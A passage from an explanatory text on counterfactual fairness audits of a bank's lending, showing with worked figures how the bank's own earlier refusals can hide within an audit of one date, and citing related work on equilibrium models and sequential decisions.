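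Giving each variable a date also resolves the puzzle about credit history. If a credit history this year requires a loan last year, and a loan requires a credit history, a person who starts with neither never gets either. The auditor can then ask how anybody gets a first loan and whether men get one more easily.

Suppose the loan applicant also applied to this bank three years ago and was refused. She borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, so she has $5,000 less in her account today. Suppose too that a refusal costs everyone the same amount, and that the bank's refusal rates three years ago were those in the synthetic data, 60.9% for women and 39.2% for men. Then the bank's own refusals have widened the average gap in balances between men and women by 21.7% of $5,000, or $1,085, which is nearly a fifth of the $5,700 gap in the loan model.

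An audit of today's records has no variable for the earlier refusals, so it counts the $1,085 as part of the effect of sex on people's finances, as though employers and the rest of society had caused all of it. The bank can then cite the audit to argue that it merely assessed the finances applicants already had.

The audit also spreads the $1,085 evenly over all women, when none of them lost that amount. A woman whom the bank would have approved as a man lost $5,000, and a woman whom it would have refused either way lost nothing through the earlier decision. For the applicant, the possible totals are:

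| What the bank would have done three years ago | Her balance as a man | Her total as a man | Decision today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not modelled (audit of one date) | $27,700 | $233,500 | Approved |
| Approved him | $31,615 | $253,075 | Approved |
| Refused him too | $26,615 | $228,075 | Approved |

The verdict in her case still holds, but only by about $3,000 if the bank would have refused her male counterpart too. For a woman with the same history and a total of $185,000, the audit of one date puts her male counterpart at $228,500. But if the bank would have refused him three years ago as well, his true total is $223,075, which is below the cutoff, and the verdict no longer holds.

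With dated variables, the auditor can also estimate the effect of the bank's earlier decision alone. She keeps the applicant's sex as female and changes only the earlier refusal to an approval. The balance becomes $27,000 and the total $215,000, so the bank would still refuse the applicant today. If the total had been $205,000 instead, the earlier refusal alone would have been enough to cause the new one. The bank already has a log of its past decisions, and an auditor should ask for it at the start.

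She still has to estimate what a refusal costs. A fairer way to do this is to compare applicants just above the old cutoff with those just below it. Comparing all refused applicants with all approved ones won't isolate that cost, because the bank refused people who already had less money.

Timing also matters in the loop between savings and pay, which may take decades to produce the full increase of $51,900. If savings affect pay only when someone changes jobs, the equations have been applied only once to an applicant in her first job, so $43,500 is the better figure for her. Equilibrium models assume that the system settles into a single state before the change and a single state after it, as Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020) make explicit in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*.

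They also discuss a bathtub with the tap running, which shows how an equilibrium can hide an effect. If someone widens the drain, water flows out faster at first. The water level and pressure then fall until the outflow matches the inflow again. Anyone who compares only the settled states will find that the drain has no effect on the outflow. An auditor who sees only settled records could likewise miss a harm that people had already offset, for instance by working longer hours.

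Ni's equilibrium calculation draws each person's noise once and holds it fixed while the system settles. If each person's luck changes every year instead, the records have a different spread and different correlations, even with the same coefficients. An auditor who unrolls the loop therefore again has to separate lasting qualities from luck, now year by year.

*Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (2025) extends counterfactual fairness from single decisions to series of decisions. The method estimates people's counterfactual records stage by stage, then trains a decision rule on the processed data. Its real-world test used data from a digital health programme, where researchers had recorded both the decisions and what followed.

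Few auditors of lending, hiring or policing will have records like that. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, say that tracing how a predictor changes the society its data comes from would require longitudinal data on its adoption, many assumptions about how society behaves, or both. They add that a decision about one person can affect others. In their example, a housing subsidy for one family changes a neighbourhood and lowers the income of a family that received nothing. In the loan case, a refusal might stop a woman from opening a business that would have employed other women, some of whom later apply to the same bank. Adding dates to the applicant's own variables would not capture that effect, because it passes through other people's records.
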